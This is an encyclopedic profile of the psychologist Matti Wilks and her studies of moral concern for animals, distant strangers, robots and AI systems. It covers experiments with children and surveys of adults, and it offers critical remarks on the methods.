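# Matti Wilks: career and research on moral concern for animals, distant people and AI

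## Career, collaborators and the path to studying concern for nonhumans

Matti Wilks is a developmental and social psychologist at the University of Edinburgh. She studies whom people care about, how much, and how that changes between early childhood and adulthood. Psychologists have long asked these questions about attitudes to other human groups, and Wilks extends them to animals, people who live far away, and robots and other artificial minds.

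All of this research is about what people believe. In *Matti Wilks on human-animal interaction and moral circle expansion* (2023), a podcast interview with the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how moral concern might widen, Wilks explained that she is not a philosopher: "My job is to understand what other people think." A finding that young children value a dog's life almost as much as a person's, for example, would describe the children's views but could not settle whether they are right.

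### The terms

A person's moral circle is the set of beings they think deserve moral concern, with those who matter most at the centre. Moral concern is the sense that a being's welfare counts and that one ought to help or protect it. In 1869 the historian William Lecky described moral progress as a widening of this circle, though psychologists such as Kirkland (2022) usually credit the image to the philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote about it in 1981.

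A woman might sit up all night with a sick sister, drive a neighbour to hospital and send twenty pounds after an earthquake abroad. She might also brake for hedgehogs, yet eat chicken without thinking about it and feel nothing when she throws away a broken toaster. Her sister is at the centre of her moral circle, with the neighbour further out and the earthquake victims further still. The hedgehog is somewhere near the edge, the chicken may be outside the circle, and the toaster certainly is.

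Moral expansiveness is how wide a person's moral circle is. Researchers usually measure it by giving people a list of beings and asking where they would place each one. The standard measure is the moral expansiveness scale, which Charlie Crimston, a friend and colleague of Wilks, developed during a PhD. Wilks thinks highly of the scale but sees a problem with interpreting its scores. A chair and a white supremacist both end up at the edge of the moral circle, the chair because it is morally irrelevant and the white supremacist because of wrongdoing.

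Moral standing helps distinguish these cases. Something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. A chair does not have it, but on most views even a very bad person does. Moral patiency is the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly, and moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong. A newborn baby has patiency without agency, since it can be wronged but cannot wrong anyone.

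Psychologists also study what kind of mind people think a being has. Perceived agency is how much people think it can plan and act, and perceived experience is how much they think it can feel. Someone might rate a chess program high on agency and close to zero on experience. Both ratings reflect people's opinions, which can be mistaken.

Speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species. Substratism means doing so because of what the being is made of, such as silicon instead of living tissue. Cultured meat, or cultivated meat, is meat grown from animal cells without raising and killing an animal.

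### Doctoral research at Queensland

The PhD in psychology that Wilks completed at the University of Queensland in 2018 was not about animals. On her student page there, *Matti Wilks*, she described her research as a study of how children see in-groups (groups they belong to) and out-groups (groups they don't belong to) in response to immoral behaviour.

Children favour their own group, even when an experimenter has only just made up the groups. Wilks puts the peak of this bias at around four years of age. Children also dislike people who behave badly. The question is how they respond when someone in their own group behaves badly, because the two tendencies then conflict.

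In an experiment that the University of Queensland (2017) announced while Wilks was a student, children joined a red or yellow group and met a puppet, Sally the Sheep, who belonged to neither. Wilks tested children aged four to five and seven to eight separately. Antisocial behaviour had an important influence on how the older children saw their groups, but not the younger ones. To explain the difference, Wilks proposed that by seven, children can weigh several competing considerations when judging a group.

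Wilks, Kirby and Nielsen (2018) found in *Children imitate antisocial in‐group members* that children liked an in-group less after it had behaved badly, but whom they imitated still depended on group membership. Wilks, Redshaw and colleagues (2019) then studied imitation among children from more than one culture in *A cross-cultural investigation of children's willingness to imitate prosocial and antisocial groups*.

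Wilks names James Kirby, a psychologist at the University of Queensland who works on compassion, as her PhD supervisor. Mark Nielsen, who studies imitation and social learning in children at the same university, was a co-author on all three of these projects and very probably supervised her too.

Another Queensland study from those years, led by Karri Neldner with Wilks, Nielsen and Jonathan Redshaw, was much closer to Wilks's later work because it directly examined whom children care about. The University of Queensland (2018) reported that children cared more about vulnerable people, such as the sick and the disabled, as they got older, and that those who said they cared more about humans also gave away more of their own stickers. The moral circle therefore seems to widen with age. Seven years later, *When development constricts our moral circle*, a four-author review by Marshall, Wilks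 and colleagues, including Neldner, collected cases where it narrows. The findings are compatible, because a child may come to care more about sick people while caring less about pigs, but they show that growing up doesn't simply mean caring about more and more beings.

### Princeton, Yale and Edinburgh

Wilks's research on children's groups overlapped with her work on animals. Her first paper on cultured meat, a survey of American consumers co-written with the animal welfare scientist Clive Phillips, came out in 2017, before she completed her doctorate. She also worked as a research fellow for the Good Food Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes alternatives to conventional meat.

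Wilks went to Princeton to study cultured meat. She spent part of 2018 as a visiting postdoctoral researcher at its University Center for Human Values, where she combined philosophical and psychological approaches to the product's prospects, according to a speaker biography, Trellis' *Matti Wilks*. People who object to cultured meat often call it unnatural, so Wilks also began to study what they mean by the word and why they think natural things are better.

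From 2019 to 2021 she was a postdoctoral researcher at Yale, where she worked with the psychologist Paul Bloom on moral development. In her doctoral studies, she had examined how children treat members of another group when the groups differ only in colour, red or yellow. At Yale she extended this work to how people treat other species, and then machines. Earlier research had found a strong bias towards one's own group at age four, so when even much older children showed no marked preference for humans over animals, Wilks had reason to think that something different was going on.

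Robots were a useful comparison. If young children were generous only towards animals, fondness for animals might fully explain it. Similar generosity towards robots and people far away would suggest something broader about how children draw the moral circle, and Wilks leans towards that interpretation.

She then moved to Edinburgh, where she is probably now a Reader, a rank between senior lecturer and professor at British universities. Her staff profile, the University of Edinburgh's *Matti Wilks*, lists her as a Lecturer, as do the notes to a podcast episode from May, The Deal with Animals' *What Sparks Change in Our View of Animals?* (2025). By August, Knowing Animals' *Children’s moral circles with Matti Wilks* (2025) lists her as a reader. A promotion that summer would explain the difference, if nobody has updated the staff profile since.

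In 2023–24 Wilks was also an affiliate of Edinburgh's Institute for Advanced Studies in the Humanities (IASH). Her summary in IASH's *Dr Matti Wilks* connects her research subjects through an interest in concern for "distant others", which include people who are distant physically, culturally or in time, nonhuman animals, and artificial entities. On this view, a chatbot and a villager on another continent belong in one research programme because both are far from the centre of most people's moral circles. This working assumption could be wrong, since Wilks herself cites research by Joshua Rottman and Crimston in which some people cared more about animals than about human out-groups.

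### Kidney donors and vegetarian children

When Wilks was asked in 2023 about the factors behind concern for others, she mentioned the work of the psychologist Abigail Marsh, which she said had "motivated a lot of my work". Marsh studies people who have given a kidney to a stranger. She compared how a group of donors and a group of non-donors responded to pictures of frightened faces. The donors were better at recognising the fear and showed a stronger response in the amygdala, a part of the brain that is active when people process fear.

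Wilks was drawn to the idea that researchers might identify the traits that lead some people to help strangers, encourage those traits in others, and check whether their moral circles widened. She called this the speculative, long-term part of her research, and the evidence so far is far from showing that it would work. The donors Marsh studied had already given a kidney. As Wilks acknowledged, showing that sensitivity to fear comes first would require following a large number of people and waiting to see which of them donated. The donors were also helping other humans, and skill at reading human faces does not necessarily lead to concern for fish or machines.

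The other puzzle is why some children in families that eat meat refuse to eat it once they learn where it comes from. They have no vegetarian at home to copy, and some of their parents do not support the decision. Many people have told Wilks that they did this as children. The subject interests her partly because children have few ways to do anything morally demanding. They cannot donate a kidney or part of a salary, but they can refuse meat. She compares these children to people who campaigned against slavery when those around them saw little wrong with it.

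Children who become vegetarian in meat-eating families are hard to explain with Wilks's leading theory, which is that people learn speciesism largely from those around them. Wilks does not think social learning is the whole explanation, and these children are a good reason for that caution.

Wilks was already working on the question at Yale. Her study compares vegetarian children from meat-eating families with vegetarian children from vegetarian families and with children who eat meat. These comparisons are sensible because the second group lets researchers separate being vegetarian from having chosen it independently. But children who become vegetarian on their own are hard to find, and the study was still unpublished in January 2023.

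Wilks acknowledges that her search for the relevant traits is not very theoretical. She gives people a wide range of personality measures and sees "what sticks". This method will turn up some associations by chance, so it needs repeating on new samples. She guesses that there are at least two routes to unusual concern, strong feeling and reasoning. Strong feeling may lead a child to refuse meat, while she suspects reasoning matters more for people who pledge part of their income to charity.

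In February 2025, Wilks was a guest on BBC Radio 4's *How selfish are we really?* According to the World Socialist Movement's review of the programme, *Realistically altruistically*, she said that psychologists still cannot adequately explain extraordinary altruists such as kidney donors. In June 2025, she gave a keynote lecture in Basel on who has an expansive moral circle.

### Collaborators

Bloom is the senior figure in the Yale work. He has written about the moral life of babies and has argued in a book that empathy is a poor guide to doing good. He and Wilks have worked together on three studies: the one in which children and adults chose between human and animal lives, one on how children and adults see robots, and one on people who have pledged to give to charity.

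Lucius Caviola and the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane joined them for the first of these. Caviola, a psychologist who works on speciesism and on how people choose charities, also co-wrote the 2025 review. Madeline Reinecke, who studies how children and adults make moral judgements about artificial agents, led the robot study.

Julia Marshall studies whom children think a person is obligated to help, as opposed to whom it would be nice to help. She and Wilks have examined whether this sense of obligation weakens with distance, and Marshall is the first author of the review. Neldner, a collaborator from Wilks's time in Queensland, studies how moral concern develops in childhood. She and Wilks worked together on the 2018 study and the review, and have also surveyed the research on what leads children to value an animal, including its beauty and how intelligent it seems.

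At Edinburgh, Wilks's closest links to research on artificial minds are Steve Loughnan and Ali Ladak. Loughnan is known for his work with Brock Bastian on the "meat paradox", that people can be fond of animals and still eat them. This is partly because people tend to play down the minds of animals they regard as food. Ladak studies moral attitudes to AI and has been affiliated with both Edinburgh and the Sentience Institute. Wilks, Loughnan and Ladak published a 2025 paper on how much mind and moral status people see in different kinds of AI, from chatbots to self-driving cars.

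Bastian Jaeger and Wilks studied whether a being's place in the moral circle depends mainly on the being or on who is judging it, a question that underlies much of her other research. They found that the two matter about equally, which is one reason she now spends so much time studying differences between people.

### Ties to charities and advocates

Wilks is a trustee of the British arm of Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. The organisation's page about her, *Matti Wilks*, mentions her research on what makes people give effectively. She has also studied people who took the organisation's pledge, so her role there is relevant when reading that study, as her Good Food Institute fellowship is when reading her work on cultured meat.

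The field is close to advocacy. In July 2025 Edinburgh hosted the Animal Advocacy Conference of the PHAIR Society, whose members study how people perceive and treat animals. Wilks and Luke McGuire, an Exeter psychologist who studies children's judgements about animals, had appeared on The Deal with Animals that May in an episode tied to the conference. Despite the conference's name, the society describes itself as scientific and "not an advocacy group". Wilks has also encountered the suspicion that this research is advocacy. She told the Sentience Institute that people often ask her why she does it, but that nobody asks this of psychologists who study prejudice against other humans.

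## Experiments with children on animals, strangers and robots

Wilks co-authored *The developmental origins of moral concern* (Neldner, Crimston and colleagues, 2018), a Queensland study that adapted Crimston's scale into a game for children. At a science museum, 151 children aged 4 to 10 placed 24 pictures, including a best friend, a sick child, a cat, a tree and a plate, on a mat marked with three circles. They put things they really cared about in the centre, things they cared about a little in the next ring, and things they didn't care about at all on the outside.

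Children's overall level of concern did not change with age, but the things they cared about did. Older children cared more about sick children, people in wheelchairs and trees, and less about cats and plates. Concern for the other 19 pictures showed no significant trend with age. With 24 separate tests, chance will produce some significant results, and the one for plates only just reached significance. The comparison between whole categories is more reliable. Children of all ages cared more about humans than about other living things, and the gap was larger among older children.

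Older children also used the middle ring more, while younger ones were more likely to leave a picture outside. In that sense the moral circle did widen, because older children cared at least a little about more things. But the researchers decided to run this analysis only after seeing the data.

Caring about something is different from thinking it has moral standing. A child who loves cats might still think it wrong to let a person drown to save a cat. Wilks and her colleagues therefore moved on to questions that made children choose.

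### Sinking boats

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Bloom told children that two boats were sinking and that nobody on board could swim. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs. The children could save one boat or say that they couldn't decide. Some questions set one person against one, two, 10 or 100 animals, and others set one animal against two, 10 or 100 people. The final sample was 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 American adults, who answered online.

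Asked to choose between saving one person and one dog, 35% of children saved the person, 28% saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Among adults, 85% saved the person and 8% the dog. Children tended to switch to saving the dogs once there were two, according to Marshall and colleagues, and 71% saved 100 dogs over one person. Most adults never switched. Wilks and Caviola write in their abstract that "almost all adults" put one human before even 100 dogs or pigs, but the figure for dogs in their results is 61%.

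Children valued pigs less than dogs. When choosing between one person and one pig, 57% of children saved the person and 18% saved the pig, but a majority saved 10 pigs over one person. Among adults, 93% saved the person and 3% the pig in the one-to-one choice. Later accounts describe the children's answers differently. Paruzel-Czachura (2024), who led a replication in Poland, writes that children switched to saving the pigs when there were six, but no question used six pigs. McGuire, Bagus and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, write that children were equally likely to save humans, dogs and pigs, although three times as many had saved the person as the pig.

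The researchers combined the seven questions about each animal into one score, weighting each question by log₂(2x), where x is the size of the larger group. The weight is 1 for one against one, 2 when the larger group has two members, about 4.3 when it has 10 and about 7.6 when it has 100. Someone who always saved the people would score 14.96, someone who always saved the animals would score −14.96, and a score of zero means valuing people and animals equally. Children averaged 0.24 for dogs and 4.58 for pigs, while adults averaged 9.89 and 12.3.

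The pattern remained when the researchers left out children who might simply have been picking the larger group, such as those who saved 10 plates over a person. Children also differed from adults when each boat held only one being. Because children might have been saying what they wanted rather than what they thought was right, the researchers ran a second study, asking 61 children aged 7 to 9 which boat "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would save. These children favoured people slightly more, scoring 1.74 for dogs and 5.15 for pigs, but still far less than adults did.

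Fondness for dogs explains part of the result. In the first study, children who regularly spent time with dogs averaged −2.26, leaning towards the dogs, while other children averaged 2.40. But adults without regular contact with dogs averaged 11.83, so familiarity cannot account for most of the gap between children and adults. Beliefs about animal minds cannot either, because children and adults gave similar ratings of how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel.

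Wilks and Caviola suggest that people learn strong speciesism from their society, perhaps in adolescence, when they find out more about how humans use animals. Children's scores did not change significantly between the ages of 5 and 9, which is consistent with a later shift. But the researchers tested no adolescents, and some of the difference between children and adults could be generational, since older adults favoured people over dogs more than younger adults did.

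McGuire and colleagues covered the missing years in a British survey on eating meat, with 100 children aged 9 to 11, 76 adolescents and 113 adults. The children were more likely than the older groups to oppose eating animals or to be unsure about it. They also relied less on the arguments that eating meat is natural and that slaughter can be humane. This is consistent with a change in the teenage years, though the survey measured views on eating meat, not on whose life to save.

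### Replications in Poland and Spain

The Polish study, which Wilks and Caviola co-wrote, used Lego figures and a runaway trolley. The 170 children aged 6 to 9 and 178 adults in the final sample decided whether the trolley should hit people or animals, which were either dogs or chimpanzees. When the choice was between one person and one dog, 58% of children and 83% of adults saved the person. When it was between one person and one chimpanzee, 72% of children and 89% of adults did.

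Polish children favoured people over dogs, while the American children in the first boat study had shown almost no preference. Paruzel-Czachura suggests that children in Poland may favour humans more strongly, but warns that the different methods make the countries hard to compare. Only one Polish child chose "can't decide", while more than a third of the American children gave that answer when choosing between one person and one dog. Having fewer undecided children would by itself raise the percentage who saved the person.

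The Polish participants also chose who should get a snack. Among the children, 71% chose the dog, but so did 61% of the adults, most of whom had been willing to sacrifice a dog for a person. Giving a dog a snack is therefore probably a weak sign of moral concern.

These studies left open whether children care less about species or less about intelligence. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, separated the two with a story about magical snow that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less clever. All could feel pain and emotion equally. The researchers told the story to 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and to 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. The children were aged 6 to 10.

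A score of −1 meant saving the person, 0 meant being unable to decide, and 1 meant saving the monkey. When the person and the monkey were equally clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and Spanish adults −0.60, while American children averaged −0.14 and Spanish children −0.18. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, the children's averages rose to 0.41 and 0.45, so they tended to save the monkey, while adults still leaned slightly towards the person.

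This is good evidence that children give less weight to species itself, but one result does not fit. When the Spanish questions set one person against five monkeys, children and adults did not differ significantly, which Caviola and colleagues find difficult to interpret. Spanish children also had no reliable preference for saving five less clever people over one clever person, although adults did. If children answer all such dilemmas less consistently than adults, their averages will be closer to zero whatever they think of monkeys. This might explain part of the gap between children and adults, but not why children favoured the cleverest monkey.

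Wilks and Caviola co-wrote the American, Polish and Spanish studies, so a replication by an independent team would add more than another from the same group.

### Strangers near and far

In *Does distance matter?*, Marshall and Wilks gave 406 American adults and children aged 5 to 9 stories in which someone needed help and a bystander, either nearby or far away, could provide it. Younger children were more likely than older children and adults to say that the bystander had to help, whatever the distance.

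The younger children usually explained this by pointing to how serious the situation was. One said, "She might have broken her leg." Older children tended to say that nobody has to help, for example because "everyone gets to choose what they want to do".

The older children's reason, that people may always choose, implies that even someone standing next to the victim has no duty. It therefore doesn't distinguish near strangers from far ones, and the study may show a change in how much children think morality demands more than a change in who is inside the moral circle.

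If older children pick up this emphasis on choice from an individualistic culture, children elsewhere should develop differently. Marshall and colleagues summarise an earlier study, led by Marshall, that supports this. Children aged 5 to 10 in five countries judged whether a parent, a friend or a stranger had to help a child who was hungry or had fallen over. The youngest children in every country thought that all three had to help. In Germany and the United States, older children thought that only parents did. In India and Japan, older children generally still thought that friends and strangers had to help too. In Uganda, older children were even more likely than younger ones to think so.

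### Robots, a toy bear and a rock

Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom published *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* in *Cognition* in 2025. It reports three experiments with a total of 415 children and one with 156 adults. In the first, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy called Matt who pushes Drew to the ground and calls Drew a mean name. Some children heard that Drew was a boy, others that Drew was a robot or a toy bear. They rated how much this hurt Drew, and how much Drew could feel anger, fear, hunger and happiness. The adults then answered the same questions. The table gives the average scores, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

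| Drew is a... | Feeling: children | Feeling: adults | Harm: children | Harm: adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | 2.50 | 2.63 | 2.78 | 2.27 |
| Robot | 1.75 | 0.34 | 2.40 | 0.76 |
| Toy bear | 1.25 | 0.29 | 2.04 | 0.86 |

Adults thought the robot felt about as little as the toy bear. Children thought it felt more than the bear but less than the boy. Their harm scores for the robot and the boy did not differ significantly, and they thought Matt deserved about as much punishment for hurting the robot as for hurting the boy. The two age groups were closer on perceived agency, with children rating the robot 2.19 and adults 1.79.

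Because someone can believe that a robot suffers without caring about it, the researchers used the third experiment to ask 148 children aged 5 to 10 whether Matt's behaviour was okay. Older children found hurting the robot more acceptable, relative to hurting the boy, than younger children did. They also thought the robot was less able to feel. The less feeling children saw in Drew, the more acceptable they found the behaviour. Perceived agency was a weaker predictor.

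Children may therefore stop caring about robots because they stop believing that robots feel, although a correlation cannot show which change comes first. Animals seem to be different, because the American children and adults largely agreed about how much dogs and pigs can feel but still disagreed about whom to save.

The toy bear's scores are a problem for the robot study. Children gave it 2.04 out of 3 for harm, and it is hard to believe that so many of them really thought a toy could suffer. They may have been pretending, as they would with a doll, and may have done the same with the robot. If older children are less willing to pretend, that could also explain the change with age.

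In the fourth experiment, the researchers tried to address this by making children give something up to be generous. Each of 151 children decided how many of four tokens to share with a boy, and did the same for a robot, a toy bear and a rock. They could use any tokens they kept to choose a prize. A child who is only pretending that a rock matters should give it nothing, but some children gave it tokens.

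On average, children gave more to the boy and the robot than to the rock, and no other differences between the four were significant. Relative to what they gave the boy, older children gave less to the robot, the bear and the rock than younger children did. Reinecke and colleagues concede that the game did not fully rule out pretending. The children also made their choices in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous. In the 2018 study, the experimenter covered her eyes while children divided their stickers.

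The robot in the stories had a humanlike body, and all the children lived in the United States or Canada. Their answers may not apply to chatbots, which Wilks has since asked adults to rate.

### The case for a narrowing moral circle

In their 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Marshall and colleagues bring together the findings on relatives, distant strangers and animals to argue that growing up can narrow the moral circle. Many philosophers and psychologists have held the opposite view. Singer argues that reason leads people to extend concern beyond their own group, and the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought children learn through reasoning to see the value of all human beings.

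Bloom took a similar position in his 2013 book *Just Babies*, which Marshall and colleagues cite as an example of the view they challenge. They also cite a 2018 paper that Bloom wrote with Marshall and other colleagues. Bloom has since co-written the animal and robot studies, and is thanked for feedback in the 2025 article.

Marshall and colleagues propose three explanations for the narrowing, which could all be true. One is social learning. Adults may tell small children to be kind to everyone, and children may pick up narrower norms later, such as individualism or speciesism. The findings from India, Japan and Uganda fit this explanation well, because older children's views depended on where they lived.

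Five-year-olds may also not yet realise that time and money are limited, or that helping one person can mean not helping another. This explanation is more plausible for the findings on distant strangers than for those on the sinking boats, where the researchers used a practice question to make clear that saving one boat meant losing the other.

The remaining explanation is that children's concepts mature. A young child may know that a place is far away without understanding how hard it would be to help someone there.

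If either of these last two explanations is right, "narrowing" may be a misleading word. A child who says a stranger must help, without having thought about what helping involves, does not necessarily have a wider moral circle than an adult, because she may have the same concern but a simpler understanding of the situation.

The 2018 sorting study is also weaker support than the article suggests. Marshall and colleagues cite it and a 2023 study as showing that younger children put more animals at the centre and older children put more people there. But in the 2018 study, the overall level of concern did not change with age, and among the animals, it fell significantly only for cats.

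Some evidence about behaviour suggests the opposite. Older children give more to strangers. In the 2018 sticker study, age and the number of stickers given away had a correlation of 0.45. Older children are also more willing to give up something of their own to correct an unfair division. *At 4.5 but not 5.5 years, children favor kin* (Spokes and Spelke, 2018) found that a preference for relatives disappeared with age when the stakes were moderately high. Other studies, however, have found that children become choosier about whom they share with as they grow older. Marshall and colleagues think the evidence on behaviour is too unclear for firm conclusions, and limit their argument to judgements about whom people ought to help or protect.

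Children's judgements and behaviour can develop differently. Neldner and colleagues cite evidence that children understand norms of sharing from the age of four but do not share equally until about eight. A young child may sincerely think that everyone should help strangers but still keep most of the stickers when asked to share them.

Marshall and colleagues leave AI, immigrants, plants and future generations to future research. Wilks had already published the robot experiments by then, and in those, too, older children showed less concern than younger ones. But the robot experiments are weaker evidence than the animal studies that concern narrows with age, because the children may have been pretending.

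## Studies of adults on AI, unusual altruism and cultured meat

Adults in the robot experiments saw almost no feeling in Drew, an imaginary robot with a humanlike body. Real AI systems are much more varied. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked Americans about 14 of them, including a vacuum cleaner, a car and a chatbot for people with mental health problems.

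Ladak, Loughnan and Wilks had already reviewed the earlier research in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Some factors that lead people to see an AI as a moral agent or patient, such as how much mind it seems to have, also apply to humans. Others are specific to AI, such as whether the person judging identifies as a science fiction fan. They called for research on the latest chatbots, which most earlier studies predated.

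### Ratings of 26 entities

The 2025 sample was 975 adults, representative of the United States in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw 13 entities drawn at random from the 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, a plate, an ant, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult human. Each entity came with a picture and a two-sentence description.

Participants answered eight questions about each entity on scales from 0 to 100. For perceived agency, they rated how much it could plan and control itself, and for perceived experience, how much it could feel pain and pleasure. For moral agency, they rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. For moral patiency, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved. The table gives average scores.

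| | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | Rock, 4.0 | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Perceived experience | Plate, 3.6 | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.3 | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 54.6 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.7 | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | 95.4 |

Jennie is a robot puppy that keeps people company, Roomba is a vacuum cleaner, and Cicero is a program by Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

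On average, people thought ChatGPT could feel about as much as a rock. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier American survey in which 10% of people said ChatGPT was sentient, so there may have been some disagreement.

Every AI scored below both an ant and a river for moral patiency, although people thought a river could feel almost nothing. People evidently have reasons to protect something besides its ability to feel, and some of these reasons may apply to machines. The four highest-scoring AIs (Jennie, a humanoid robot, a four-legged industrial robot and the Tesla) all have physical bodies, and some participants may have thought it wrong to damage somebody's car. Ladak and colleagues ran a further analysis and think this is unlikely to explain their results, but they acknowledge that their questions could not fully separate concern for an AI from concern for its owner.

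The Tesla's score for moral agency did not differ significantly from a chimpanzee's and was far below that of a corporation or an adult human. ChatGPT's score was close to a cat's. Half of the score comes from ratings of how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, so someone horrified by road deaths could give the Tesla a high rating without blaming the car.

Cicero had the highest perceived agency of any AI, and its description mentioned deception, but only two other AIs scored lower on moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people respond to how much damage a system could do. A car can kill someone and a mental health chatbot can hurt a vulnerable user, while a program that lies in a board game does little harm.

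### How perceived mind relates to moral ratings

People who saw more mind in an AI also tended to give it higher moral ratings. When perceived experience was 10 points higher, moral patiency was on average 4.3 points higher, with perceived agency held constant. The same difference in perceived agency went with only 2 more points of moral patiency. For moral agency, the differences were similar, at 2.6 points for experience and 2.8 for agency.

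These relationships are fairly weak. Perceived mind accounted for 18% of the variation in moral patiency scores for AIs and 11% of the variation in moral agency scores. By the same calculation, an AI that seemed to have no mind would still score about 32 out of 100 for moral agency, more than three times the plate's score. Either people hold mindless machines partly responsible for harm, or the questions also measured something else, such as anger at the company that made them.

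As with the children's ratings of Drew, the correlation does not show which comes first. Someone fond of a robot puppy may decide afterwards that it has feelings. The results also come from one country at one time, and participants read about the systems without using them. The lack of direct use probably matters, because in an experiment that Ladak and colleagues cite, people saw more mind in ChatGPT after reading its answers to just three prompts.

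### Attempts to change how people see an AI

Imagining another person's thoughts and feelings can improve attitudes towards groups such as elderly or disabled people. In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) tested whether it would do the same for a farmed pig and an artificial mind.

In the first experiment, 271 Americans read about a pig that lives in a crowded shed until it is slaughtered. In the second, 273 Americans read about an emulation, a software copy of a scanned human brain, that works in a factory under unpleasant conditions until humans shut it down as obsolete. The researchers told a third of the participants to imagine how the pig or emulation felt, told another third to stay objective, and gave the rest no instructions. They included the last group because telling people to be objective can suppress empathy,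 which makes imagining someone's feelings look more effective than it is.

The table shows average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagine its feelings | No instructions | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy while reading about the pig | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.03 |
| Moral concern for farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 |
| Empathy while reading about the emulation | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Moral concern for emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |

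Moral concern did not differ significantly between the three groups in either experiment. The instructions also had no significant overall effect on speciesism or substratism. The researchers measured substratism by adapting an existing speciesism questionnaire.

Ladak and colleagues nevertheless argue that imagining feelings had a hidden benefit. In the emulation experiment, they estimated that, compared with imagining the emulation's feelings, staying objective reduced concern by 0.07 standardised units through lower empathy and by 0.05 through a weaker sense of closeness. But staying objective also seemed to increase concern by 0.14 in some way they had not measured, so the overall difference was close to zero.

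This argument is weaker than the main result. The researchers randomly assigned people to imagine the emulation's feelings, but not to feel empathy. People who already cared about artificial minds may have felt more empathy, in which case the analysis would exaggerate its benefit. The supposed benefit of objectivity could then be just the amount needed to bring the total effect back to zero.

The experiments also lacked a comparison group that read nothing. Learning about the pig's life may have increased everyone's concern, whatever instructions they received. The samples were large enough to detect small to medium effects, but a very small benefit remains possible.

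The Sentience Institute listed Wilks as a member of its advisory board when it announced the paper in November 2023, and her co-author Jacy Reese Anthis co-founded the institute. The institute wants to widen moral concern, so it would presumably have preferred a positive result. This makes it less likely that the authors' sympathies explain the result they reported.

Changing what people believe about an AI seems to increase moral concern for it more than asking them to imagine its feelings. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 people in total. They described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Calling it sentient increased moral consideration for AI more than calling it autonomous did, but calling it autonomous had a larger effect on how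 threatening AI seemed.

This is better evidence about causes than the ratings of 26 entities, because the researchers controlled what people read. It agrees with the finding that moral patiency is more closely related to perceived experience than to perceived agency. It may also help explain why the emulation experiment failed, since all three groups had read that the emulation suffered psychologically and so already had the information that seems to matter most. However, Anthis worked on both projects, so the two teams are not independent.

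Participants also saw an AI as more autonomous when it was described as sentient and, to a lesser extent, as more sentient when it was described as autonomous. A company that advertises how independently its product works may therefore lead some customers to think the product can feel.

### How much depends on the person judging

Most research on the moral circle has looked at features of the being judged, such as its beauty or intelligence. To find out how much this leaves out, Jaeger and Wilks (2023), in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, studied 836 people in the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They divided the variation in moral concern into differences between beings, differences between the people judging them, and particular pairings of person and being.

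Suppose Ana and Ben rate their concern for a dog and a robot from 0 to 10.

| | Dog | Robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Ana's average is 1 point above the overall average of 5, and so is the dog's. Adding these together predicts that Ana will give the dog 7, but she gives it 8. The extra point reflects Ana's particular soft spot for dogs, which is separate from her general generosity and the dog's general popularity.

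The total variation is the sum of each rating's squared distance from 5. The distances are 3, −1, −1 and −1, so the total is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. Differences between Ana and Ben account for 4 of this, because each of the four ratings comes from someone whose average is 1 point above or below 5. Differences between the dog and the robot account for another 4 in the same way. The remaining 4 comes from the pairings, so each share is a third.

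The real split was similar. Wilks told the Sentience Institute that each part accounted for about 30% of the variation, which leaves roughly 10% unexplained. An earlier version of the paper, *A variance component analysis of the moral circle*, reports few differences between the four countries.

The percentages depend on what people rate. A list that runs from a best friend to a dinner plate will make differences between the things rated look more important than a list of farm animals would. But the size of the pairing effect is a problem for any theory that only ranks people by how wide their moral circles are. Knowing that Ana is generous overall and that most people like dogs is not enough to predict how she will treat a particular dog, let alone a chatbot.

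### People who pledge a tenth of their income

Wilks looked for the traits behind unusual concern in *Who gives?* (2023), a study with Bloom and Jessica McCurdy of people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income to charity. The study had 536 participants in six countries. In *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*, Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reports that 294 had taken the pledge and 240 were in a comparison group from the same countries, a total of 534 rather than 536.

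The pledgers had wider moral circles and were more willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. They also enjoyed difficult thinking more and scored higher on two parts of a questionnaire about utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. They may also have been less inclined to favour hierarchies between social groups, though the evidence for this was tentative.

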